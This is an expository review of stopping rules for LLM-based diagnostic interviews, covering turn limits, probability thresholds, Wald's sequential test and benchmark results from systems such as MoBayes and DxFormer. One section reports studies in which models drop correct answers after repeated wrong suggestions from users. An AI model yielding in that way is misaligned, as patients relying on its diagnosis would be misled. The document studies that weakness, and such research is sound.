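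One LLM plays the patient and answers from the case record. Another plays the doctor and is given a list of possible conditions, but not how many the patient has. The doctor can ask up to 20 questions and may give its final answer earlier, although it is prompted to keep investigating after finding one likely diagnosis. If it hasn't answered by the limit, the program requests a final answer.

None of the six models that played the doctor named exactly the right set of conditions in more than 10% of interviews. Among DDXPlus patients with a single condition, the best model, GPT-5.6, did so in 27%, and models often found the condition but added wrong ones. The full DDXPlus records contained enough information for a simple statistical classifier to name the right set for 79% to 99% of patients, depending on how many conditions they had.

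GPT-5.6 stopped on its own after a median of seven questions. To test whether this was too early, Kesmen and colleagues took 200 of the DDXPlus cases, removed the model's diagnosis from the conversation and told it to keep questioning the patient, up to the limit of 20. They also gave the transcript up to each turn to a fresh copy of the model and asked which diagnoses the evidence supported. They kept these answers out of the interview so they couldn't influence the next question.

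The extra questions added mostly wrong diagnoses. After 20 questions, the readings contained an average of 1.3 correct diagnoses for patients with two conditions, 1.4 for those with three and 1.9 for those with four. The team also measured the overlap between the named and true diagnoses by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. This overlap did not rise after the natural stop.

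Four open-weight models showed the same pattern. For their patients with one condition, the share of readings that were exactly right fell from 25% after three questions to 15% at the end. The chance that a true diagnosis would appear in at least one reading rose by 6.6 percentage points after the stop, but the chance for wrong diagnoses that fitted the case well also rose, by 6.1 points. Nearly all of the increase therefore came from having more readings in which a diagnosis could appear.

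### Why the extra questions didn't help

A separate experiment in CLIMB compared GPT-5.6 with a decision tree, a program that follows a branching sequence of questions learned from other patients. The patients had one or two of seven respiratory conditions, which gives 28 possible diagnoses. Since log₂ 28 is 4.8, five perfect yes-or-no answers could in principle distinguish them all. Both systems could ask up to 20 questions from the same menu of 49, with fixed answers taken from the record.

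| | Questions asked | Bits gained per question | Right set named |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition: decision tree | 10.0 | 0.42 | 92.9% |
| One condition: GPT-5.6 | 20 in almost every case | 0.27 | 35.7% |
| Two conditions: decision tree | 7.5 | 0.53 | 81.5% |
| Two conditions: GPT-5.6 | 20 in almost every case | 0.26 | 17.3% |

A separate statistical model calculated the bits from how much each answer reduced the uncertainty, counting only as many questions as the tree asked. Even the tree needed more questions than the ideal minimum. GPT-5.6's questions were between half and two-thirds as informative as the tree's, so it would have needed many more to learn as much.

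Poor questions explain only part of the failure. When GPT-5.6 received answers to the tree's questions instead of its own, it named the right set of conditions for 47% of patients with one condition and 23% of those with two. When it received answers to every question on the menu, the figures were 42% and 26%. A higher turn limit could at most supply all of these answers, so it couldn't fix the errors that remained.

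The questions also tended to follow the opening complaint. Kesmen and colleagues looked at interviews by the open-weight models in which the patient had a second condition as severe as the one behind the opening complaint. The first condition typically appeared in the readings after four questions and the second after eleven. In 46% of these interviews, the model stopped before the second appeared.

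The team gives a mathematical reason why further questions may appear to add little when a system treats diagnoses as mutually exclusive. On average, a question can't remove more entropy than the differential contains. With 49 diseases and a leading probability of 0.95, that is at most 0.57 bits, as calculated above, even if the 0.95 is badly wrong. Overconfidence therefore makes the threshold easier to reach and every remaining question look less useful.

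These results may not generalise widely. Kesmen and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, the patients were synthetic, and telling a model to continue after it has reached a diagnosis is artificial. Most stopping rules also assume a single disease, whereas three-quarters of these patients had several. But patients with one condition also gained nothing from the extra questions, so multiple conditions can't fully explain the lack of benefit.

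### What the system is told about the limit

How the prompt presents the turn limit can affect when a model stops. In CLIMB's earlier runs, the instructions at the top of the conversation included the number of questions asked so far, and the open-weight models stopped after a median of 8 to 14 questions. In the main runs, a line after every answer gave the count as "n of 20", and these models stopped after 17 to 20 questions, often using all 20. GPT-5.6 stopped after seven questions in both versions.

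This wasn't a controlled test, because both the position and the wording of the counter changed, and it is unclear which mattered. Perhaps the repeated "of 20" made the limit look like a target. The format also affected GPT-5.6, which used all 20 questions in 334 of the 336 menu-based interviews. The point at which a model stops asking questions is therefore weak evidence that it has learned enough about the patient.

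In *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking*, Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a limit that the model couldn't see. The program cut off any conversation after 15 turns, to keep the interview practical before an appointment. Six volunteers played 66 scripted patients for several versions of a chatbot based on Qwen3-14B, a small open model. One prompt set out the interview in order, from the main symptom through past illnesses to family history, smoking and alcohol, and told the chatbot to finish once it had sufficient information. A minimal prompt told it to end the conversation when appropriate. Each prompt ran with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it writes.

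Three physicians then checked how much of the relevant history each chatbot had collected:

| Chatbot | All items | Main complaint | Past illnesses | Family history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt, thinking | 72.3% | 79.0% | 93.0% | 98.2% |
| Detailed prompt, no thinking | 59.8% | 77.3% | 36.0% | 7.1% |
| Minimal prompt, thinking | 60.5% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 58.9% |
| Minimal prompt, no thinking | 54.0% | 60.4% | 45.6% | 21.4% |

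With the detailed prompt, the chatbot covered the main complaint about equally well with and without thinking. But without thinking, it rarely asked about family history, which came near the end of its prescribed order. Thawinwisan and colleagues report that the versions without thinking tended to stay on early topics, and they acknowledge that the hidden turn limit may have lowered coverage of later ones. A chatbot can't reserve turns for later topics if it isn't given the number remaining.

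The study doesn't show which ending instruction works better, because the rest of the prompt changed along with it. The team didn't analyse where the conversations stopped, and they measured the history collected rather than diagnostic accuracy. The study does suggest that, as a precaution, any system with a tight turn limit should ask its essential questions first.

### When more conversation makes the answer worse

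Extra turns can also lead a system to abandon a correct answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested this with 17 models and three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. They first had each model choose between the correct answer and one wrong option. If it chose correctly, they proposed another wrong option each turn and asked the model to stick or switch, until it switched or the options ran out.

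On questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the models averaged 57.4% when they saw all the options at once, but only 41.0% of their answers were correct and survived every suggestion. A model that resists each wrong suggestion 95% of the time would keep its answer through ten of them only 60% of the time. Three Qwen 3 models finished at about 13% on the two sets with four options per question, close to the 12.5% expected from tossing a coin at each of the three decisions.

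GPT-5.2, the strongest model tested, hardly lost any correct answers. It was much less reliable when Guo and colleagues removed the correct answer and made "none of the above" the target, as a form of abstention. On difficult cases from the medical journal *JAMA* and its sister journals, GPT-5.2 kept the correct answer to the end for 76% of questions but kept its abstention for only 49%.

The paper reports that abstention fell about twice as far as accuracy on average, but the size of that fall is doubtful. For every model, the paper gives the same starting figure for abstention as for accuracy, although the text describes several models as abstaining at or below chance. The final percentages don't depend on those starting figures, so they are safer to compare.

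A model should sometimes revise its response, so Guo and colleagues also offered the correct answer after an abstention. On the *JAMA* cases, GPT-5.2 accepted the correct answer 93% of the time and a wrong suggestion 20% of the time. The older GPT-4o accepted correct answers 94% of the time but wrong ones 53% of the time, so its high acceptance of correct answers is weak evidence of good judgement.

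None of these later turns contained new clinical evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that asking about symptoms makes diagnosis worse. Its result applies to patients who suggest their own explanations ("could it be Lyme disease?"), and a longer dialogue gives them more chances to do so. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) cites earlier research in which models failed because they lost track of constraints from previous turns or couldn't reconcile conflicting instructions, rather than because the text was long. A system can reduce the risk by keeping its probabilities outside the conversation and updating them only when the patient reports a finding. Abstention is also safer if the program then ends the questioning, so that further suggestions can't change the LLM's decision.

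### When a higher limit helps

Raising the limit can help only if dialogues are reaching it. In CLIMB's ordinary interviews, GPT-5.6 typically stopped after seven of the 20 questions allowed, so a limit of 40 would have changed little. Raising a limit of five could help with 49 equally likely diseases, because five yes-or-no questions can't always identify the disease, even if every answer is accurate.

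Designers can estimate how much a model could gain from asking more questions by testing it with the complete record. For DDXPlus patients with one condition, Gemini 3.8 Flash named exactly the right set of conditions for 76% when it had the record and 22% when it had to ask, so better information could help it a lot. GPT-5.6 scored 30% and 27%, so it would gain almost nothing from more questions until it became better at using the answers.

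A system that diagnoses much less accurately in conversation than from a summary doesn't necessarily need more turns. In *KlinikeBench*, DeepSeek-v4-pro named the right diagnosis for 63.9% of patients from a standard intake summary and 29.4% through conversation, while GPT-5.4 did 12.9 percentage points better in conversation. Both had ten patient turns, so DeepSeek's problem was at least partly how it used them.

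Raising the turn limit is most justified when a dialogue reaches it with two or more plausible diagnoses left and an unasked question that would distinguish them. If the remaining questions repeat earlier ones or concern only the leading diagnosis, choosing better questions is likely to help more than adding turns. When a patient may need emergency care, the delay from further questions can outweigh their benefit.

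## Thresholds on the leading diagnosis

A probability threshold ends the questioning when the leading diagnosis is likely enough, rather than after a fixed number of turns. After each turn, the system compares the leading diagnosis's probability, p₁(t), with a preset threshold τ and commits to that diagnosis if p₁(t) ≥ τ. MeDxAgent sets τ at 0.95 and MedClarify at 0.97. The rule is appealing because τ appears to limit the error rate, so a clinic that chooses 0.97 expects at most three wrong diagnoses in every hundred.

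### The guarantee

That expectation is correct if the probabilities are calibrated given everything said so far. Calibrated here means that among all patients with identical conversations up to this turn, the share who have the leading disease equals its top-1 probability.

To see why, sort the patients who receive a diagnosis into groups, one for each complete conversation that led the system to commit. In every group the top-1 probability is at least τ, so at most 1 − τ of the patients have some other disease. Since this is true of every group, it is true of all the committed patients together:

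P(wrong | committed) = E[1 − p₁(T) | committed] ≤ 1 − τ

Here T is the turn at which the system commits to a diagnosis, and E is the average over the patients for whom it commits. T can be 2 for one patient and 20 for another. The system can even choose when to commit by watching the score, because it sees only the conversation. It therefore stops for all patients with the same conversation or for none of them, and can't pick out those whose diagnosis is wrong.

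The actual error is usually below the maximum because the last answer takes the probability past τ. Suppose two diseases start at even odds and each answer multiplies or divides the odds by 4. If τ is 0.97, the odds must reach 32.3 to 1, and the first odds above that are 64 to 1. One diagnosis in 65 is then wrong, or 1.5% instead of 3%.

The guarantee covers only diagnoses that cross the threshold, so it doesn't apply to a guess the system makes at the turn limit. It is also an average, so if three of 100 committed diagnoses are wrong, all three could be missed heart attacks. This is one reason to let the threshold depend on the harm an error would do.

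Calibration given everything said so far is also a stricter condition than the one researchers usually test. Suppose 100 diagnoses each have a score of 0.97 and 97 of them are right. The score is calibrated overall, but the diagnoses could be right for all 50 patients who answered clearly and for only 47 of the 50 who hedged. In a clinic where most patients hedge, the error rate would be close to 6%.

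The guarantee also doesn't apply to grades of plausibility, such as the raw scores in MedClarify. *Value of Information* (2026) includes a prompt for a threshold rule with a similar scale. The LLM rates its confidence from 1 to 100, but the prompt defines everything from 81 to 100 as "very strong evidence", with no distinction between an 85 and a 97.

### Wald's test

The idea of stopping when the evidence reaches a set level goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who developed it at Columbia University during the Second World War, when the US military wanted to inspect supplies with fewer measurements. He published it in 1945. The usual practice was to fix the number of observations in advance. Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* instead compares two hypotheses, H₁ and H₀, after every observation x by updating a likelihood ratio:

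Λₙ = [P(x₁ | H₁) / P(x₁ | H₀)] × … × [P(xₙ | H₁) / P(xₙ | H₀)]

The test accepts H₁ if the ratio rises to an upper limit A, accepts H₀ if it falls to a lower limit B, and otherwise takes another observation. Wald showed how to choose the limits from the error rates the user will tolerate. If α is the chance of accepting H₁ when H₀ is true, and β is the chance of accepting H₀ when H₁ is true, then A is about (1 − β)/α and B is about β/(1 − α).

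With α and β both at 0.03, A is 32.3 and B is 1/32.3. A diagnostic system choosing between two equally likely diseases with a threshold of 0.97 stops at the same points.

The upper limit works because any series of answers that brings the ratio to A is at least A times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Together, these series have a probability of at most 1 under H₁, so their probability under H₀ is at most 1/A. If a patient doesn't have the disease, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 32.3 is therefore at most about 3%, however many times the system checks.

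Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Their proof assumes two hypotheses and independent observations of the same kind. A diagnostic dialogue has dozens of hypotheses, a different question at every turn and answers that are often related, so the rule is no longer guaranteed to be the fastest. The limit on errors still holds as long as the system calculates the probabilities correctly.

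Wald's limits also apply to the evidence alone, while a threshold on the top-1 probability accounts for how common each disease is, which makes a large difference for rare diseases.

### Rare diseases need more answers

By Bayes' rule, the odds of a disease after the patient's answers are the odds before them multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the answers. Reaching a probability of 0.97 from even odds requires a likelihood ratio of about 32. A disease that starts at 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so the likelihood ratio must be 99 times as large, or about 3,200.

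If every answer multiplies the odds by 4, three answers are enough in the first case (4³ = 64) and six in the second (4⁶ = 4,096). The table gives the ratio and the number of such answers for other starting points and thresholds.

| Starting probability | To reach 0.90 | To reach 0.97 | To reach 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 (2 answers) | 32 (3 answers) | 99 (4 answers) |
| 10% | 81 (4 answers) | 291 (5 answers) | 891 (5 answers) |
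| 1% | 891 (5 answers) | 3,201 (6 answers) | 9,801 (7 answers) |
| 0.1% | 8,991 (7 answers) | 32,300 (8 answers) | 98,901 (9 answers) |

The extra answers are necessary. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, or 100 in 10,000. A certain set of answers is given by 97% of patients with the disease and 3% of those without it, which is a likelihood ratio of 32. Those answers would come from 97 patients with the disease and 297 without it, so a system that diagnosed the disease at this point would be wrong about three times out of four.

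Under a turn limit, though, the requirement can be impossible for a rare disease to meet. If each answer only doubles the odds, a disease that starts at 1% needs 12 answers to reach 0.97. With a limit of ten turns, its probability can rise no higher than 0.91, even if every answer supports it.

Some answers also lower the probability of the correct diagnosis. Suppose each question is about a symptom that 80% of patients with the disease have and 20% of other patients have. A yes multiplies the odds of the disease by 4, and a no divides them by 4. A patient with the disease then needs an average of five questions to reach a probability of 0.97 when starting from 0.5, and ten when starting from 0.01. Within ten turns, 93% of patients with the disease who start at 0.5 reach the threshold, compared with 69% of those who start at 0.01 (ignoring the chance that a rival disease reaches it first).

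If no diagnosis has reached the threshold by the turn limit, the outcome depends on whether the system has to guess or can abstain. If it has to guess, it may name a more common disease that happens to be in the lead. If it abstains, patients with rare diseases will be over-represented among those it refers to a clinician, and referral may be the best outcome for them.

A designer could avoid the handicap by giving every disease the same starting probability. Kesmen and colleagues tried this in MoBayes. Accuracy rose from 62% to 77% on the rarest third of diseases but fell from 76% to 65% on the middle third. Each change amounts to two patients, so the test is too small to show whether equal starting probabilities help. They would also make the final probability too high for any disease that is rare in the clinic.

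### False crossings

Noisy scores weaken the guarantee, because the system stops at the first one that reaches τ. Take a patient whose leading diagnosis stays wrong throughout the dialogue. Suppose random variation gives that diagnosis a 3% chance of crossing the threshold at each check, independently of the other checks. Over ten checks, the chance of at least one false crossing is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.26

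Over 20 checks, the total chance is 46%. To keep it at 3% over ten checks, the chance at each check would have to be about 0.3%.

Wald's bound shows that correct probabilities don't accumulate errors in this way. A posterior includes all the earlier evidence, and patients who don't have a disease tend to give answers that lower its probability. When an LLM generates a new score each turn, the score can jump without new evidence, so every turn adds another chance of falsely crossing the threshold.

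The 26% assumes that errors are independent across turns, but an LLM that misreads a case at turn 3 will often misread it the same way at turn 4. If the error were identical at every turn, ten checks would carry the same 3% chance of a false crossing as one. Most real systems probably fall between these two cases. Measuring calibration only at the end of the dialogue can't show where, because false crossings happen at earlier turns.

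### DxFormer: a threshold of 0.99

*DxFormer* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system with this rule. Earlier programs had learned by trial and error when to stop asking, and they often asked about only one or two symptoms before giving a diagnosis. In the real consultations behind the test data, doctor and patient discussed seven or eight. Chen and colleagues blamed the programs' low accuracy on asking too few questions, and split the job between two neural networks. One chooses the next symptom to ask about, and the other estimates the probability of each disease from the symptoms collected so far. The questioning ends when the highest probability passes 0.99 or after ten turns, and the system then gives its leading diagnosis.

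They tested DxFormer on three sets of consultations from Chinese medical websites, with a program that looked up each answer in the record:

| Dataset | Diseases | Average turns | DxFormer accuracy | Best earlier system | Simple classifier with all symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dxy | 5 | 6.3 | 81.7% | 80.2% | 85.6% |
| MZ-4 | 4 | 8.7 | 74.3% | 73.1% | 75.7% |
| MZ-10 | 10 | 7.6 | 63.3% | 50.5% | 70.6% |

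DxFormer was 63% accurate with a threshold of 0.99, but that figure includes the diagnoses it had to give at the turn limit. Without separate results for the dialogues that crossed the threshold, we can't tell how well calibrated the 0.99 was.

The last column points to a different problem. A calibrated classifier that is right for 71% of patients has an average top-1 probability of 0.71, so it can't reach 0.99 for every patient and stay calibrated, even when it has every symptom in the record. With a threshold of 0.99, the system will therefore either keep asking some patients questions until the turn limit or stop early because it is overconfident.

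Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.9 reduced both the number of turns and accuracy. Raising the turn limit above 20 brought accuracy to about 78% on MZ-4 and 70% on MZ-10. Chen and colleagues recommend choosing the limit first, at the point where accuracy stops improving, and then lowering the threshold until the dialogues are acceptably short. They call their stopping rule "simple and crude" and say its reliability needs discussion.

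### Chain-of-Diagnosis: five thresholds compared

LLMs made it possible to apply the same rule to thousands of diseases. *CoD, Towards an Interpretable Medical Agent using Chain of Diagnosis* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2024) describes DiagnosisGPT, a 34-billion-parameter model that covers 9,604 diseases. At each turn, the model summarises the symptoms, picks candidate diseases, reasons about each one and writes out confidences that add up to 1. If the highest confidence exceeds the threshold τ, it diagnoses that disease. Otherwise it asks about another symptom.

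DiagnosisGPT learned to write these confidences from 48,020 synthetic cases, which GPT-4 generated from disease encyclopedias. Whenever GPT-4's worked example gave a wrong disease a confidence of τ or more, the team had GPT-4 redo it until the example was acceptable. The training examples therefore contained no confident wrong diagnoses. This may teach the model caution, but not how often a diagnosis with a confidence of 0.6 is correct.

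The team varied τ on 1,148 cases drawn from real consultations. In each case, GPT-4 played the patient, and DiagnosisGPT could ask up to five questions before choosing among three diseases.

| Threshold τ | Average questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 56.9% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 61.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 62.4% |
| 0.6 | 3.1 | 64.5% |
| 0.7 | 4.2 | 65.3% |

The first 0.7 questions added 4.4 percentage points, and the next 3.5 added 4.0. At τ = 0.7, the average number of questions is close to the limit of five, so the limit ends many of the dialogues and a higher threshold could change little.

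The threshold improved accuracy beyond the effect of asking more questions. When retrained to decide when to stop, the model asked 0.8 questions on average and was right 59.2% of the time. With τ = 0.4, it asked slightly fewer and was right 61.3% of the time.

The paper also reports an accuracy above 90% on all three of its datasets at a threshold of 0.55, but this result isn't comparable with the table. Chen and colleagues gave the model all the symptoms at once and counted only the cases in which its confidence exceeded 0.55. The table counts every case, including those in which the model ran out of questions. The higher figure is a selective accuracy, which is hard to interpret without knowing the share of patients it covers.

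These confidence scores also transfer poorly to other datasets. When Kesmen and colleagues ran DiagnosisGPT on 100 patients from DDXPlus, it committed to a diagnosis for all 100 and was right for 11. This low accuracy may be partly because it chose from its own list of thousands of diseases, which the team then had to match to the 49 in DDXPlus, but its confidence still didn't indicate that it was unreliable on these patients.

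### MoBayes: warm-up, threshold, limit and abstention

MoBayes comes closest to meeting the conditions of the guarantee because it calculates its probabilities with Bayes' rule from a table of symptom frequencies. By default it asks 12 to 20 questions. From turn 12, it commits to a diagnosis as soon as a disease's probability reaches τ, and it abstains if none has by turn 20.

Kesmen and colleagues added the 12-turn warm-up because a symptom shared by many diseases can make a common disease rank first before the system has asked anything that would distinguish it from the alternatives. The warm-up protects against early scores that are too high. It would be unnecessary if the probabilities were fully calibrated, because a calibrated score already reflects how little the patient has said. The warm-up also reduces the number of checks from 20 to nine, which in the example above would lower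 the chance of a false crossing from 46% to 24%. However, a patient whose first three answers are enough for a diagnosis still has to answer nine more questions, whereas MedClarify would have stopped by turn ten at the latest.

In the main test, GPT-5.4-nano played 50 patients drawn from DDXPlus. The test compared six versions of MoBayes, each using a different inexpensive LLM to handle the wording, with six LLMs that ran the whole interview alone and could also abstain.

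| | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Leading diagnosis right, all patients | Cost per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano | 96% | 81% | 78% | 1.4 cents |
| MoBayes with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 96% | 77% | 74% | 1.6 cents |
| MoBayes with Llama-4-Scout | 92% | 61% | 56% | 1.0 cents |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 78% | 64% | 60% | 19.6 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 96% | 63% | 60% | 25.0 cents |

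The best version did well for its price. The paper also states that every version of MoBayes beats every LLM working alone at matched coverage, but its own figures contradict this. At 96% coverage, the Llama-4-Scout version of MoBayes was right 58% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right 63% of the time.

With 50 patients, the 95% confidence intervals for selective accuracy are wide, running from 69% to 92% for the best version and from 50% to 79% for GPT-5.4. MoBayes also got 70%, 76% and 78% of leading diagnoses right in three experiments in the paper that seem to use the same configuration. But a second set of 50 patients supports the main result. Over all 100, the best version had a selective accuracy of 84.5% at 97% coverage, while GPT-5.4-nano on its own, instructed to reason by Bayes' rule in words, had 62% at 92%.

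MoBayes had a considerable advantage in this test because its frequencies came from about a million DDXPlus records, the same collection that supplied the test patients. The team therefore repeated the comparison with 18 diseases and a frequency table that GPT-5.4 had written from its own knowledge. This time, MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano diagnosed 90% of patients and was right for 78% of those, while GPT-5.4 alone diagnosed 86% and was right for 81% of those, so MoBayes no longer had a lead over the larger model. GPT-5.4-nano alone diagnosed only 36% of patients and was right for 72% of those, so the separate calculation still helped the small model a great deal.

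On 100 cases from AgentClinic-MedQA, which turns exam questions into consultations, MoBayes again had to rely on a table written by an LLM. It gave a diagnosis in 94% of cases and was right in 74.5% of those. GPT-5.4-nano with step-by-step reasoning gave one in 80% of cases and was right in 88.8% of those. The evidence for MoBayes's calculation is therefore strongest where good statistics are available.

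### Trading coverage for selective accuracy

The appendix to the MoBayes paper shows, for each version, that raising τ lowers coverage and usually raises selective accuracy. The counts of right and wrong diagnoses below are calculated from the appendix's percentages for the 50 patients.

| τ | GPT-5.4-nano: coverage | Selective accuracy | Right / wrong | Gemini Flash Lite: coverage | Selective accuracy | Right / wrong |
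|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 78% | 39 / 11 | 100% | 74% | 37 / 13 |
| 0.20 | 96% | 81% | 39 / 9 | 96% | 77% | 37 / 11 |
| 0.60 | 86% | 81% | 35 / 8 | 74% | 81% | 30 / 7 |
| 0.80 | 72% | 86% | 31 / 5 | 64% | 88% | 28 / 4 |
| 0.95 | 64% | 88% | 28 / 4 | 58% | 97% | 28 / 1 |

Raising the threshold from 0.20 to 0.95 avoids ten wrong diagnoses but loses nine correct ones with Gemini Flash Lite, and avoids five wrong diagnoses but loses eleven correct ones with GPT-5.4-nano. Whether either trade-off is worthwhile depends on how quickly a clinician can see the patients the system does not diagnose.

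Kesmen and colleagues chose τ for each version by maximising the harmonic mean of selective accuracy (SA) and coverage (C), 2 × SA × C / (SA + C). This measure penalises lost coverage heavily. For GPT-5.4-nano it is 0.88 at τ = 0.20 and 0.74 at τ = 0.95, so it favours the lower threshold, and the headline result of 81% selective accuracy at 96% coverage matches the row for 0.20. At that setting, the system may commit to a diagnosis that it considers only 20% likely. The team tuned and scored each threshold on the same 50 patients, leaving out one patient at a time during tuning. It used one threshold for all diseases because 50 patients were too few to set one for each.

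At a threshold of 0.95, the guarantee would allow at most 5% of committed diagnoses to be wrong. Only the Gemini version met this, while the other five had selective accuracies of 83% to 90%. For any one version, the excess errors could be due to chance. If the true error rate were 5%, four or more errors in 32 diagnoses would still occur about 7% of the time. Chance is less likely to explain the excess in all five, though they faced largely the same patients, so the same bad luck could have affected them all.

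The mix of test patients may explain some of the shortfall. MoBayes took its starting probabilities from the disease frequencies in DDXPlus, where the most common disease is about 200 times as frequent as the rarest. The team picked the test patients to cover the range of diseases, so the rarest third of diseases supplied 13 of the 50 patients. Probabilities that are right for one mix of patients will be wrong for another. Accuracy also fell short when the symptom table didn't fit the patients. With a table from GPT-5.4 and patients generated from Gemini's table, diagnoses with a probability above 0.90 were right only 80% of the time.

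More importantly, these experiments don't test stopping, because every session in the sweep ran to its full length and the team applied each threshold to the final probabilities. The results measure how well τ works for deciding whether to give a diagnosis at the end, not for stopping at the first crossing. In live use, a threshold of 0.20 would probably end most dialogues at turn 12, the first turn the warm-up allows, but the sweep didn't measure accuracy there. It also can't detect false crossings, where a score rises above τ at turn 13, for example, and falls back by turn 20.

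### Confident and wrong

The same appendix examines the 83 wrong diagnoses that the six versions committed to at their chosen thresholds. In 41 of them, the system had recorded a yes to more than two questions about symptoms absent from the patient's record. The simulated patient may have invented the symptom, or the LLM may have misread the reply. Successful sessions averaged 1.3 such errors and failed ones 3.5. In another 16, the table couldn't clearly separate the leading diseases even when it received every true finding.

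A false yes changes the odds in Bayes' rule as much as a true one. If each yes multiplies the odds of a disease by 4, three false ones multiply them by 64, which is enough to raise the probability of a wrong diagnosis from 0.5 to above 0.97. A higher threshold only increases the number of false answers needed to reach it.

Confused patients produce more of these errors, and the threshold did little to catch them. When GPT-5.4-nano played patients with poor recall who gave inconsistent answers, selective accuracy fell from 81% to 71%, but coverage stayed at 96%. Kesmen and colleagues present the steady coverage as robustness, but a system that is meant to abstain when unsure would have been safer if its coverage had fallen too.

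MoBayes can also count the same evidence twice. In a consultation the paper prints in full, it asks a patient with a collapsed lung whether they smoke, asks four questions later whether they are a former smoker, and treats the two answers as independent.

Better questions may help more than a higher threshold. In another experiment with GPT-5.4-nano, once one of the three leading diseases had reached a probability of 0.3, MoBayes gave extra weight to questions that would separate them. Selective accuracy rose from 83% to 96%, while coverage stayed at 92%. No threshold in the sweep came close to matching both figures. This variant was the best of five tested on the same 50 simulated patients, so the true gain is probably smaller, and real patients may not answer such targeted questions as clearly.

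## The confidence gap, and how the three criteria combine

A top-1 probability of 0.60 can occur with very different confidence gaps. If the second most likely disease has a probability of 0.39, the gap is 0.21 and all other diseases share the remaining 0.01. If no other disease has a probability above 0.01, the gap is at least 0.59 and at least 40 diseases share the remaining 0.40.

If the probabilities are calibrated, the leading diagnosis is wrong for 40% of patients in both situations, so the gap adds no information about the chance of error. It does show how much another question could help. Ruling out the nearest rival would raise the probability of the leading diagnosis to 0.98 in the close race, but only to 0.61 in the scattered differential.

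The gap is therefore more obviously useful for choosing a question than for deciding when to stop. A system with a gap threshold of 0.50 would stop and give a diagnosis in the scattered case but keep asking questions in the close race, although its diagnosis would be equally likely to be wrong in both. Stopping in the scattered case makes sense only if more questions can't help, and then it might be better to abstain than to give a diagnosis.

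### Difference or ratio

A stopping rule can also compare the two leading diagnoses by division. The ratio p₁/p₂ gives the odds of the leader against its nearest rival, ignoring all other diseases. These invented differentials show how the two measures differ:

| Differential | p₁ | p₂ | Gap | Ratio | Chance the leader is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 1.5 | 40% |
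| Scattered | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 60 | 40% |
| 25 equal rivals | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 25 | 50% |
| Four equal rivals | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.85 | 29 | 12% |
| One rival | 0.925 | 0.075 | 0.85 | 12 | 7.5% |

A leading diagnosis can be 25 times as probable as any other and still be wrong half the time, if 25 rivals share the remaining probability equally. In general, a ratio of R between the top two of K diseases guarantees only that the top-1 probability is at least R / (R + K − 1). For a ratio of 25, this minimum is 0.96 with two diseases, 0.86 with five and 0.34 with the 49 in DDXPlus.

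The ratio has the advantage of changing only when an answer favors one of the two leading diseases over the other. Suppose the leader has a probability of 0.50, its nearest rival has 0.10 and a group of other diseases shares 0.40. An answer that rules out the whole group raises the leader to 0.83 and the rival to 0.17. The gap grows from 0.40 to 0.67, but the ratio stays at 5 because the answer gives no evidence about which of the two is right.

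### Wald's test with more than two hypotheses

Wald's sequential test compares two hypotheses, and statisticians have extended it to handle more. Dragalin, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (1999), in *Multihypothesis sequential probability ratio tests*, analysed two versions. The first, which Baum and Veeravalli had proposed earlier in the 1990s, stops when the posterior probability of some hypothesis is high enough. This is the probability threshold of the previous section. The second is a ratio rule, which stops when one hypothesis explains the data better than every rival by a set factor.

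Dragalin and colleagues proved that both are *asymptotically optimal*: as the tolerated error rate shrinks towards zero, the ratio of their average number of observations to the smallest average any test could achieve tends to 1. The result also covers observations that are related to each other or differ in kind, as a patient's answers do.

The choice between the two versions stops mattering when the series of observations is very long. With two diseases, a ratio of 32 guarantees a top-1 probability of 0.97. With 49 diseases, the ratio must be up to 48 times as large to guarantee the same, which takes at most three more answers if each answer multiplies the ratio by 4. Three extra answers are a negligible share of a very long series but a large share of a ten-turn dialogue, so the proof is little help in choosing between the rules at realistic thresholds. Both tests also take the observations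 as they come, whereas a diagnostic system chooses its next question.

Neither version subtracts one probability from another. This hardly matters at very high thresholds, because a gap close to 1 requires a top-1 probability close to 1. At lower thresholds, a designer who uses a subtracted gap has to work out which probabilities would allow the dialogue to stop.

### INTERNIST-1 and its 90-point lead

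The practice of stopping when one diagnosis leads the next by a set margin dates back at least to the early 1980s. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) described a program that covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings. Each disease gained points for the findings it explained and lost points for expected findings that the patient lacked and for findings it left unexplained. The program concluded the leading diagnosis when its score was at least 90 points above that of the nearest competitor, regardless of the score itself. The team chose 90 because it slightly exceeds the 80 points given for a finding that occurs in only one disease.

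Points add up across findings, as log odds do in Bayes' rule. A lead in points is therefore more like a ratio of probabilities than a difference between them, although the team set the weights by judgement rather than from measured frequencies.

The size of the lead also determined what the program asked next. When the runner-up was 46 to 89 points behind, the program asked about findings specific to the leader. When two to four diagnoses were within 45 points of the top, it looked for questions that would separate them. When five or more were that close, it asked about findings common in those diagnoses, so that a "no" could eliminate some of them. If the program ran out of useful questions before any diagnosis had the required lead, it listed the candidates and reported that it could not decide between them.

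Miller and colleagues tested the program on 19 difficult published hospital cases with 43 major diagnoses between them:

| | Firm diagnoses | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTERNIST-1 | 22 | 17 | 77% |
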